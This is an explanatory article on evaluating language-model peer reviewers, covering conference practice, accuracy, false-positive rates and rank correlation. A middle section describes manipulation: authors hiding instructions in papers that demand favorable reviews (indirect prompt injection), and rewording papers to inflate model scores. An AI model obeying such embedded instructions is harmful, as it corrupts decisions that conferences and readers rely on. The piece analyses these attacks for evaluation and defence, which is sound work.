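# Ranking correlation and false-positive rates as measures of LLM reviewers under manipulation

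## How language models score papers and how authors manipulate them

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where submissions have grown faster than the supply of qualified reviewers. One of the largest is the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 meeting, AAAI-26, received more than 30,000 papers, about double the previous year's number, and needed over 28,000 committee members to handle them.

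Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, can review a paper in minutes. An "LLM reviewer" is any such model that reads a paper or a student's answer and returns a written assessment, a score, or both. Authors who expect a model to read their work have a reason to write for the model, and some already do. How much harm this causes depends on how people use the model's output.

### From file to decision

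The AAAI-26 review system converted each paper's PDF into plain text with simple formatting marks, then gave the model both versions. The model examined the paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and wrote a final version. Biswas and colleagues ran this process on all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under a dollar each.

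AAAI did not ask its system for scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did collect scores, testing 12 models on 898 papers from two other leading conferences, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each model returned a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, a confidence level and an overall rating on the conference's own scale. Ratings for NeurIPS 2022 were whole numbers from 1 to 10, while those for ICLR could only be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10.

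Sorting papers by score ranks them only roughly, since a single rating on a six-value scale divides thousands of papers into at most six groups. Averaging several reviews breaks many of the ties.

The last step turns the list into decisions. A fixed cutoff accepts everything at or above a set score, like the pass mark on an exam. A quota accepts a set number or share of the highest-scored papers. Program committees don't apply either rule mechanically, because senior members also read and discuss the reviews, but a conference with limited room roughly follows a quota.

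The choice between a score cutoff and a quota matters even when nobody cheats. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher on average than the human reviewers had, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. A cutoff that suits human scores would therefore accept far too many papers with Llama-3.3-70B and too few with GPT-5.4, while a quota would accept the same number with either model.

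### What one wrong score does

In a hypothetical set of six papers, A to F score 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and only the first three deserve acceptance. A fixed cutoff of 6 and a quota of three both select those papers. If F gains two undeserved points, it overtakes E and ties with D. The ranking is then wrong, but both rules still accept only A, B and C.

If D gets the two points instead, its score becomes 7. Under the cutoff, the conference accepts four papers, including D, which doesn't deserve acceptance. Under the quota, D takes C's place, so the conference wrongly accepts D and wrongly rejects C.

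Averaging a paper's review scores reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei, et al., 2026) analyzed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, or just under four reviews per paper. A two-point error in one review therefore moves a typical paper's mean score by about half a point. That doesn't change the decision for most papers, but it can for a paper near the acceptance threshold.

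Mistakes early in the process are harder to contain because they carry into both the written review and the score. This happens when the conversion from PDF garbles an equation or picks up a sentence that no human reader would see. Some respondents to the AAAI-26 survey complained that the system had misread equations and tables. If the system produces a written review and not only a score, a human can at least check the review against the paper.

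The effect of a wrong score also depends on when it is given. AAAI runs its 2027 reviewing in two phases and rejects papers with sufficiently negative first-phase reviews without letting the authors reply. A wrongly low score at that point is final, whereas a wrongly high one sends the paper to additional reviewers, who may catch the error. AAAI bases first-phase decisions on human ratings, so manipulating a model's score can't yet save a paper there, but it could at any conference that counted a model's rating in the first phase.

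### The reference judgment

To judge whether a model's score is wrong, researchers compare it with a reference judgment, which is the human score or decision on the same paper. The reference judgment is an opinion, since there is no objective measure of a paper's quality, and a second set of human reviewers often disagrees with the first.

Baumann and colleagues compared how well scores from human and AI-generated reviews predicted the final decisions on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranks the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71%. But the committee saw these ratings before deciding, and human reviews outnumbered AI-generated ones by almost four to one across the conference, so the human averages usually rested on more reviews.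 The result is therefore good evidence that human scores agree better with the committee, but weaker evidence that they come closer to the papers' merit.

The AAAI-26 survey also suggests that when a model and a human disagree, the human is not always right. Among committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would likely have caught. Recent reference judgments may also contain machine opinions, because some human reviewers at recent conferences had a chatbot write their reviews. Older data, such as the NeurIPS 2022 reviews that Li and colleagues used, predate that problem.

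Researchers can measure score inflation without human judgments. They score a clean text, score a version of the same text manipulated to raise its score, and subtract the first score from the second. They still need human judgments of the papers as a reference to tell whether the inflation put papers in the wrong order or got bad ones accepted.

### Where LLM reviewing stands

AAAI-26 was the first major conference to add an official AI review to every paper in full review. Each AI review was clearly labeled and accompanied at least two human reviews, without replacing any human reviewer. Among survey respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Survey participation was voluntary, so these figures may not represent everyone involved.

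AAAI is continuing its AI review pilot for the 2027 conference. The AI reviews again contain no ratings or recommendations, and the assigned reviewers see them only after submitting their own.

Unofficial use is harder to detect and probably matters more for scores. Baumann and colleagues report that software for detecting machine-written text labeled 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as AI-generated. Unlike AAAI's official reviews, these included ratings, which were recorded alongside those of human reviewers. This is now the main way a model's score enters into decisions at large conferences. ICLR permits some use of LLMs in reviewing, but its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model.

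The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wrote two policies on the use of LLMs in reviewing for 2026 because researchers disagreed about it. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explained that some saw an opportunity to improve peer review and others a grave danger to academia. Policy A forbids LLMs at every stage of reviewing. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to ask for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers.

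To enforce Policy A, the organizers hid text in every submitted PDF that told any model reading it to include two phrases, chosen at random for each paper, in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions, meaning that it rejected them without completing the review. The penalty was for misconduct in reviewing, not for manipulated text in the 497 papers. The organizers acknowledged that the trap was easy to evade and might catch only the most careless users, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

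NeurIPS used a similar trap in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the hidden text in a paper and at first rejected it because he believed its authors had put the text there. He reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second paper.

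### Hidden instructions

Auer's suspicion was reasonable, because authors had been caught doing that a year earlier. A hidden instruction is text that an author places in a document for a model to obey, usually where a human reader will not notice it. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported such instructions in papers on arXiv, a public server where researchers post work, often before peer review. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and counted 18 papers. Ten simply demanded a favorable review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two made both requests. The other three specified which strengths the review should stress and which trivial weaknesses it should mention.

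Lin treats 18 as a lower bound because an author can hide an instruction in the version sent for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The search found only instructions that authors had left in. Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint servers or in published journals.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) has since described a hidden instruction in a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher has retracted that paper. The article also describes a preprint on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found no hidden instructions. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published work, found one inside a figure in the preprint. The journal version does not contain it, which fits Lin's suspicion that authors remove such instructions.

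These instructions can work because a model receives the user's request and the paper as one sequence of text, with no dependable way to distinguish instructions from material to assess. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may treat a command in the paper like the user's request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the command comes through a document instead of from the user. Converting the paper to text makes the trick easier, since it can discard the color and font size that hid the words from human readers.

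In tests of ICML's trap shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the organizers' hidden text more than 80% of the time. That text only asked them to add two harmless phrases, so they may comply less often when asked to change a verdict. The user's wording also matters, since hidden instructions had no effect in Lin's tests when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Some authors have defended hidden instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers, much like ICML's. Lin answers that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, whereas those in the 18 papers all favored the author. This seems right, and ICML's use of random phrases shows that neutral instructions are practical. Conferences have not accepted the defense. ICLR treats inserting a hidden instruction as attempted collusion, and as actual collusion between author and reviewer if it produces a positive review. AAAI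 lists prompt injection among offenses whose penalties can range from desk rejection to a ban of several years.

### Rewording

The other kind of manipulation is rewording, which hides nothing in the paper but changes its style or phrasing to raise its score without improving its content. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and had an LLM rewrite whole papers. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) changed only the abstract, which took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper. Scores rose in both studies, and Gal notes that the result is hard to distinguish from ordinary scientific editing.

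That resemblance is why no current rule forbids it. ICML's 2026 call for papers bans prompt injection but lets authors use LLMs to help with their writing. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose LLM use for tasks such as designing experiments or interpreting results, but only recommends disclosing edits for readability. AAAI comes closest to a ban, since it punishes authors who submit several LLM-rewritten variants of one paper to improve their odds, but an author who rewords a paper and submits it once does not break that rule. A rewrite that misstated the findings would be treated differently, because ICLR holds authors responsible for any falsehood a model introduces.

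A workable ban on rewriting papers to please a model would be hard to write. Clear prose is a virtue in a paper, and conferences ask reviewers to judge it, so a rewritten paper may deserve some of its extra score. An author could make the same edit to help human readers or to please a model, and organizers cannot tell which from the finished text.

Whichever method an author uses, the immediate result is a higher score. How much harm follows depends on whether the papers are still ranked in the right order and how much bad work is accepted. Rank correlation measures the first, using a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two orderings agree. The false-positive rate measures the second, as the share of work rejected by the reference judgment that the LLM reviewer accepts.

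## Accuracy, false positives and false negatives

### The decision table

A reviewer is right when it accepts a deserving paper or rejects an undeserving one, and wrong when it does the reverse. "Deserving" means only that the reference judgment accepts the paper. Comparing an LLM reviewer's decisions with the reference judgments therefore sorts the papers into four groups:

| | LLM reviewer accepts | LLM reviewer rejects |
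|---|---|---|
| **Reference judgment accepts** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Reference judgment rejects** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Four quantities follow from these counts, with N standing for the total number of papers:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N, the share of all decisions that match the reference judgment.
- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of undeserving papers that the reviewer accepts.
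- False-negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP), the share of deserving papers that the reviewer rejects.
- Base rate, p = (TP + FN) / N, the share of all papers that the reference judgment accepts.

The same table works for human reviewers. In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analyzed 882 of these papers, 118 of which the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. If the first committee supplies the reference judgment, the other 764 papers divide like this:

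| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepts** | 99 | 107 |
| **First committee rejects** | 96 | 462 |

The second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted, an FNR of 52%. It accepted 96 of the 558 that the first had rejected, an FPR of 17%. Its accuracy was 73%. The choice of the first committee as the reference is arbitrary, but swapping the two changes little. The FPR becomes 19% and the FNR 49%.

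Although the second committee's FPR was only 17%, 96 of the 195 papers it accepted were false positives. Undeserving papers outnumbered deserving ones by almost three to one, so accepting even a small share of them produced almost as many false positives as true positives. The FPR alone therefore doesn't measure how much of the accepted work is bad, which also depends on the base rate and the FNR.

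### Accuracy and the base rate

Accuracy combines the two error rates into one number. Undeserving papers make up 1 − p of the total, and the reviewer accepts a share of them equal to the FPR, so false positives account for FPR(1 − p) of all decisions. By the same reasoning, false negatives account for FNR·p. Every other decision is correct:

accuracy = 1 − FPR(1 − p) − FNR·p

Researchers who evaluate medical tests and other classifiers use the same formula with different terms. *Mind your prevalence!* expresses accuracy as an average of sensitivity (1 − FNR) and specificity (1 − FPR), with weights set by the base rate.

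A useless reviewer can have high accuracy when most papers should be rejected. A reviewer that rejects every paper has an FPR of zero and an FNR of 100%, so its accuracy is 1 − p, where p is the share of papers that should be accepted. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference's main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.52%. Measured against those decisions, a program that rejected every submission would have been 75.5% accurate.

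Experienced human reviewers barely beat blanket rejection on accuracy. In the 2021 experiment, the second committee matched the first committee's decisions on 561 of 764 papers, while rejecting everything would have matched them on 558. But the second committee accepted 99 of the papers that the first had accepted, and blanket rejection would have found none of them.

The base rate also makes accuracy hard to compare between venues. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows that a test with fixed error rates becomes more accurate as the base rate rises if its sensitivity exceeds its specificity, and less accurate if the reverse is true. An LLM reviewer's sensitivity exceeds its specificity when its FPR is higher than its FNR. Suppose a lenient reviewer has an FPR of 45% and an FNR of 17%. It would be 62% accurate at a conference with the NeurIPS 2025 base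 rate, and 75% accurate at a workshop where 70% of papers deserve acceptance. Its error rates are the same at both venues, but a smaller share of the workshop's submissions are bad papers that it could wrongly accept.

A common remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR. It gives both groups equal weight whatever their sizes, so a reviewer that rejects everything scores 50%. This solves the base-rate problem, but a rise in one error rate can still be offset by an equal fall in the other, leaving the score unchanged.

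### Errors that offset each other

Consider an invented conference with 1,000 papers, of which 400 deserve acceptance. An LLM reviewer scores them and accepts everything above a fixed cutoff. Then many authors, good and bad alike, manipulate their papers to raise their scores, and the reviewer scores the papers again:

| | Clean papers | Manipulated papers |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 30% | 48% |
| FNR | 45% | 26% |
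| Undeserving papers accepted | 180 | 288 |
| Deserving papers rejected | 180 | 104 |
| All papers accepted | 400 | 584 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 60.8% |

Manipulation gets 108 more undeserving papers accepted, an increase of 60%. It also gets 76 deserving papers accepted that the reviewer had been rejecting. Total errors therefore rise by only 32, and accuracy falls by 3.2 percentage points. In a test on a few hundred papers, a drop of that size could easily look like random variation. Balanced accuracy is even less useful because it rises from 62.5% to 63%.

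Accuracy stays the same in this example if the FNR falls by 1.5 points for each point added to the FPR, because there are 1.5 times as many undeserving papers as deserving ones. The FNR fell by 19 points, and would have had to fall by 27 for accuracy to show none of the damage. At a more selective conference, it would have to fall further.

The 76 rescued papers are a real benefit, and accuracy is right to count them if wrongly accepting a paper is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one. Often the two errors are not equally harmful. An author can submit a wrongly rejected paper elsewhere, whereas a wrongly accepted one enters the published record and rewards whoever manipulated it. Other organizers might worry more about losing good work. Publishing both error rates lets readers apply their own weights, which a single accuracy figure does not.

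### The acceptance rate

The example also changed the number of papers that the reviewer accepted. The acceptance rate, a, consists of the undeserving papers that get in plus the deserving ones that do:

a = FPR(1 − p) + (1 − FNR)p

For the manipulated papers, this gives an acceptance rate of 0.48 × 0.6 + 0.74 × 0.4 = 0.584. Epidemiologists use the same identity to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. Conference organizers know their acceptance rate without reference judgments, so a sudden jump is an early warning of inflated scores, though it doesn't show whether the additional papers are good.

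A quota removes that warning by holding the acceptance rate fixed. Suppose the organizers set it equal to the base rate, so that there are exactly as many places as deserving papers. Putting a = p into the identity and cancelling p from both sides leaves:

FPR(1 − p) = FNR·p

The left side is the share of decisions that are false positives, and the right side is the share that are false negatives. The two shares are equal because every undeserving paper that gets a place takes it from a deserving one, so the two error rates rise and fall together.

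With 400 places in the invented conference, the outcome in the right-hand column of the table is impossible. If manipulation raised the FPR from 30% to 35%, the reviewer would accept 210 undeserving papers and so reject 210 deserving ones. The FNR would rise to 52.5% and accuracy would fall to 58%. Fewer false negatives can no longer offset more false positives, so accuracy falls as the FPR rises.

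Under such a quota, an undeserving paper gets in only if it ranks above a deserving one. The FPR therefore measures ordering, but only near the acceptance line. Two strong papers or two very weak ones can swap ranks without affecting the FPR, but either swap would change Spearman's rho, which measures rank correlation over the whole list.

With a fixed cutoff, the FPR also measures leniency, because a general rise in scores raises the FPR and lowers the FNR even if the ranking stays perfect. Organizers who see a high FPR with a fixed cutoff may therefore only need to raise the cutoff. If the FPR is high under a quota that matches the base rate, they need a reviewer that is better at telling good papers from bad ones.

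The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 behaved almost as if they had such a quota, since they accepted similar numbers of papers and their disagreements split almost evenly between the two kinds of error. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs reported that space played a negligible role and that the venue could have held more papers, yet the acceptance rate was similar to previous years. Human committees seem to keep the rate steady through shared expectations.

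### Other meanings of "false positive"

So far, "false positive" has meant an undeserving paper that the reviewer accepts. In automated grading, the equivalent is a wrong answer marked right. Researchers also use the term for reporting an error that is not in the paper and for flagging an honest text as manipulated. The rates are not comparable, and a low rate for one does not imply low rates for the others.

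In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve reviewing systems, including general-purpose models, publicly available review tools and their own system, Skepthical. They prepared four copies of each of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They left one copy clean and planted mistakes in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general content of the other three. The 357 planted mistakes ranged from subtle to blatant. The team used the altered copies to measure how many planted mistakes each system found, and the clean copies to measure how often it reported errors that don't exist.

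A clean copy may still contain its authors' mistakes, so a complaint about it is not automatically false. Zubeldia and colleagues had panels of language models judge complaints about citations and general content, and used software to check those about numbers and mathematics. Their false-positive rate is the share of a system's complaints about clean copies that were clearly false. The nine systems other than two small open-weight models all had rates below 9% on astrophysics. On machine learning, six of the nine had rates below 10% and the other three had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%.

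This rate divides by the number of complaints made, whereas the FPR for decisions divides by the number of undeserving papers. It is therefore more comparable to the share of accepted papers that are undeserving (almost half in the NeurIPS experiment) than to the 17% FPR. A true counterpart to the FPR would require counting all the correct statements that a reviewer could have wrongly criticized, which no one can sensibly do.

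When the false-positive rate is measured as a share of all complaints, it can rise even as the number of false complaints falls. Zubeldia and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to referee clean machine-learning papers. With a one-sentence prompt, it made 131 complaints, 12 of them false. With long, detailed instructions, it made 69 complaints, 9 of them false. The rate rose from 9% to 13% because the detailed instructions sharply reduced general comments, which are rarely wrong. The same instructions raised the share of planted errors that GPT-5.5 found in machine-learning papers from 64% to 81%, so most authors would prefer the reports with detailed instructions despite their higher false-positive rate.

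A poor reviewer can also have the lowest false-positive rate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the one-sentence request, had the lowest rate on machine learning (3.5%) but found only 11% of the planted errors. Skepthical did well on both measures, with false-positive rates of 2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning. Those two rates need some caution because Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical complaints. Systems also went wrong most often on mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical complaints about the astrophysics papers and 67% of those about the machine learning papers were false.

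For software that looks for manipulation, a false positive is an innocent document flagged as manipulated. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports a false-positive rate of about 0.092% for a tool that detects hidden instructions, or three false alarms among 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. NeurIPS (2026) used a different kind of detector, for machine-written text, to screen position papers and put its false-positive rate below 0.1%. Neither figure measures how many bad papers a reviewer accepts.

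### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The best-known error rates for an LLM reviewer come from a project to automate research itself. The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several universities, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers needed a way to judge thousands of pages of output, so they built a reviewer too. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, with the conference's own decisions as the reference. A later version used a newer model and more papers. Both studies took their human figures from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment:

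| Reviewer | Papers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 73% | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, cutoff of 6 | ICLR 2022 | 66% | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 65% | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 63% | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The GPT-4o result depends heavily on the cutoff. When Lu and colleagues used the model's own accept or reject decisions, accuracy was 70%, the highest of any setting they tried, but the model rejected 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted (the FNR). Accepting every paper it scored 6 or higher reduced the FNR to 39% but raised the FPR from 4% to 31%. They chose this less accurate setting, which seems sensible for a reviewer that has to recognize good papers.

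Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem. It accepted 95% of the papers ICLR had rejected, but only 20% with a cutoff of 8. Most of its false positives therefore came from leniency, which a cutoff can correct. It still ranked papers poorly, since the same cutoff made it reject 61% of the papers ICLR had accepted.

The accuracy formula also shows that these results are inconsistent. Lu and colleagues list an accuracy of 59% for rejecting everything, which implies a base rate of 41%, but the accuracy and error rates of their models imply a base rate of about 37%. At that base rate, rejecting everything would be about 63% accurate, and the chosen setting would beat it by roughly three points instead of seven.

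The later version, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the reviewer as performing "on par with human reviewers". On ICLR 2025 papers its balanced accuracy does equal the human figure, at 66%. But the human committee accepted 17% of undeserving papers and rejected 52% of deserving ones, and the model's rates were the reverse. Balanced accuracy hides this difference because it averages the two rates. If the model had made mistakes at the same rate on the 558 papers that the first NeurIPS committee rejected, it would have accepted about 290 of them, compared with 96 for the second committee.

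The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the humans and the model judged papers from different conferences. That probably doesn't explain a 35-point gap in the FPR, given that the margin of error on the model's figure is about 10 points. The researchers had not altered these submissions to mislead the model. A study of manipulation therefore needs the FPR on unaltered papers as a baseline, since a high rate after manipulation may have been high before it.

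In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, an extended version of the *Nature* paper, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) also tested how much the instructions matter. With the standard instructions, a single o4-mini review had an FPR of 45% and an FNR of 15%. Adding an instruction to reject when uncertain lowered the FPR to 18%, but raised the FNR to 41% and accuracy from 65% to 74%. Encouraging acceptance instead produced an FPR of 88% and an FNR of zero. Yamada and colleagues concluded that neither addition was a meaningful improvement. The stricter instruction hardly changed balanced accuracy, so their conclusion is fair if that is the goal. But for a conference worried about accepting bad papers, cutting the FPR by more than half is a large improvement, and it brings the model close to the human FPR.

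It is less clear whether the stricter instruction changed the order of the papers or only the model's willingness to accept them. Yamada and colleagues report an unchanged AUC of 0.70, but this may not show that the order was about as good as before. The AUC is normally the chance that an accepted paper outscores a rejected one. However, nearly all the AUC values they report equal the average of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR, which is what the AUC becomes when researchers calculate it from accept or reject decisions instead of scores. If Yamada and colleagues calculated it this way, it contains no information about order beyond the two error rates. Settling the question would require the scores.

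## Rank correlation and the case for preferring it to accuracy

A reviewer's scores contain more information than its accept-or-reject decisions because they rank all the papers. Rank correlation measures how closely that ranking matches the one in the reference judgment.

### Spearman's rho

The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. Researchers rank the papers once by the human scores and once by the model's scores, then correlate the two sets of ranks. If no papers tie, the calculation simplifies to:

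rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of papers, d is the difference between a paper's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose human reviewers and two models, X and Y, score five papers, with ranks in brackets:

| Paper | Human average | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 (1) | 8.5 (1) | 6.1 (2) |
| B | 6.3 (2) | 6.8 (4) | 6.6 (1) |
| C | 5.5 (3) | 8.0 (2) | 4.2 (4) |
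| D | 4.3 (4) | 7.2 (3) | 4.9 (3) |
| E | 3.0 (5) | 5.9 (5) | 2.8 (5) |

For Model X, the rank differences are 0, −2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so rho = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Model Y.

Model X scored every paper higher than the humans did, but this has no effect on rho, which depends only on the papers' ranks. Subtracting two points from all of Model X's scores, for example, would leave rho unchanged.

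### Kendall's tau and AUC

Kendall's tau compares papers two at a time. It is the number of pairs that the model and the humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five papers make ten pairs. Model X reverses two pairs (B and C, B and D), so its tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Model Y also reverses two (A and B, C and D), so its tau is also 0.6.

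Rho separates the two models because it squares the rank differences. One paper two places out of position counts as much as four papers each one place out. Tau is easier to interpret, since a value of 0.6 means the model and the humans agree on 80% of pairs. It is also usually closer to zero than rho, so a tau from one study can't be compared with a rho from another. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports both for rankings of research proposals. Individual humans' rankings correlated with the average ranking of a human panel with a rho of 0.61 and a tau of 0.57, while those of GPT-4.1, an older model, had a rho of 0.48 and a tau of 0.42.

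The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that an accepted paper outscores a rejected one, with a tie counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the conference accepted papers A and B, there are six ways to pair an accepted paper with a rejected one. Model Y scores the accepted paper higher in all six pairs, for an AUC of 1. Model X does so in four, for an AUC of 0.67.

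AUC therefore shows whether a model's errors cross the acceptance line, which neither rho nor tau does. Calculating it requires only the conference's decisions as a reference, so researchers can also use it where human scores are not public. But a model can have a perfect AUC and still rank the accepted papers in the wrong order.

### Ties and small samples

Coarse scales produce many ties. Tied papers share the average of the ranks they occupy, so two papers tied for second and third place both get rank 2.5. The short formula is then no longer exact, so researchers have to calculate Pearson's r on the ranks directly.

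Heavy ties also limit how high rho can go. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 current models review submissions to ICLR 2027, which uses a four-point scale. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample a rating of 2. If no human averages were tied, the highest possible rho for such ratings would be about 0.35, even if the one paper rated differently had the highest or lowest human average.

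Part of the problem is the rating scale rather than the model's judgment. Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On a small set of ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's AUC was 0.49 with its ratings and 0.66 with its percentiles. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 0.51 and 0.72. A study that collects only coarse ratings can therefore make a model look unable to rank papers when it can.

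Small samples add random error. The standard error of rho, or how much it typically varies between samples, is roughly 1/√(n − 1) for n papers. That is about 0.03 for 1,286 papers, 0.06 for 300 and 0.21 for 24, and a 95% margin of error is about twice as large. The formula is exact only when the true correlation is zero, and it overstates the error when the correlation is strong. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) estimated the error by resampling the data instead. For a rho of 0.52 on 300 papers, the 95% interval was 0.43 to 0.59, which implies a standard error of about 0.04.

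### The argument for ranking and its limits

The case for preferring rho to accuracy is that a conference with limited places has to choose among papers, so its decisions depend on their order. A lenient reviewer and a strict one who both rank the papers correctly are equally useful for choosing, and they have the same rho. Their accuracy can differ greatly, because accuracy depends on the cutoff and the base rate. Low accuracy may mean only that the cutoff is in the wrong place, whereas low rho means that the reviewer disagrees with the reference about which papers are better.

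LLM reviewers differ widely in leniency. Guo compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released in February and September 2026, on 57 papers. The later version moved 25 papers from the accept side of the scale to the reject side and none the other way. The two versions' percentiles still had a rank correlation of 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or more, so the ranking also changed, but less than the severity did. Differences from human reviewers can be just as large. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 rated papers 1.46 points higher than humans on average.

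Instructions also affect leniency. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared five models with human reviewers on 120 ICLR papers. With standard instructions, all five models gave average ratings 0.4 to 2.9 points higher than the humans did. With strict instructions, three gave lower ratings than the humans. Across all these combinations of model and instructions, rho ranged from 0.40 to 0.62.

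Leniency matters much less among human reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014. The model divided each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so leniency explained about 9% of the variation in scores, and differences of opinion about individual papers explained 46%. Using ranks removes only the disagreement due to leniency.

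Ranking removes the effect of leniency only if the same reviewer scores every paper. At a conference, different papers go to different reviewers, and a paper with a lenient reviewer moves up the ranking. This is a particular concern when some reviewers paste in ratings from whichever chatbot they use, because differences in leniency between models then put papers in the wrong order and lower rho.

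Under a quota, decisions depend on order only around the acceptance line, but rho gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. Suppose a conference accepts 25 of 100 papers. If a model ranks the top 50 perfectly but reverses the order of the bottom 50, rho falls to 0.75, although every decision is correct. Swapping the papers ranked 21 to 25 with those ranked 26 to 30 in an otherwise perfect ranking leaves rho above 0.99, but a fifth of the accepted papers should have been rejected.

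Real models also rank some parts of the list better than others. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third chosen for talks, which are reserved for the best papers. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated the talks significantly higher than the posters. Human ratings did separate talks from posters, though those ratings had also helped determine which papers got talks.

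Coarse ratings may explain part of that failure, but probably not all of it. Guo also gave the models papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognized. GPT-6.1 Sol's median percentile was 56.5 for both the award papers and the ordinary submissions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon separated the two groups much better, with medians of 77 and 58. A conference can tolerate poor ranking at the top if it uses a model to screen out weak papers, but not if it uses one to pick talks. Rho alone doesn't show how well a model ranks the top papers.

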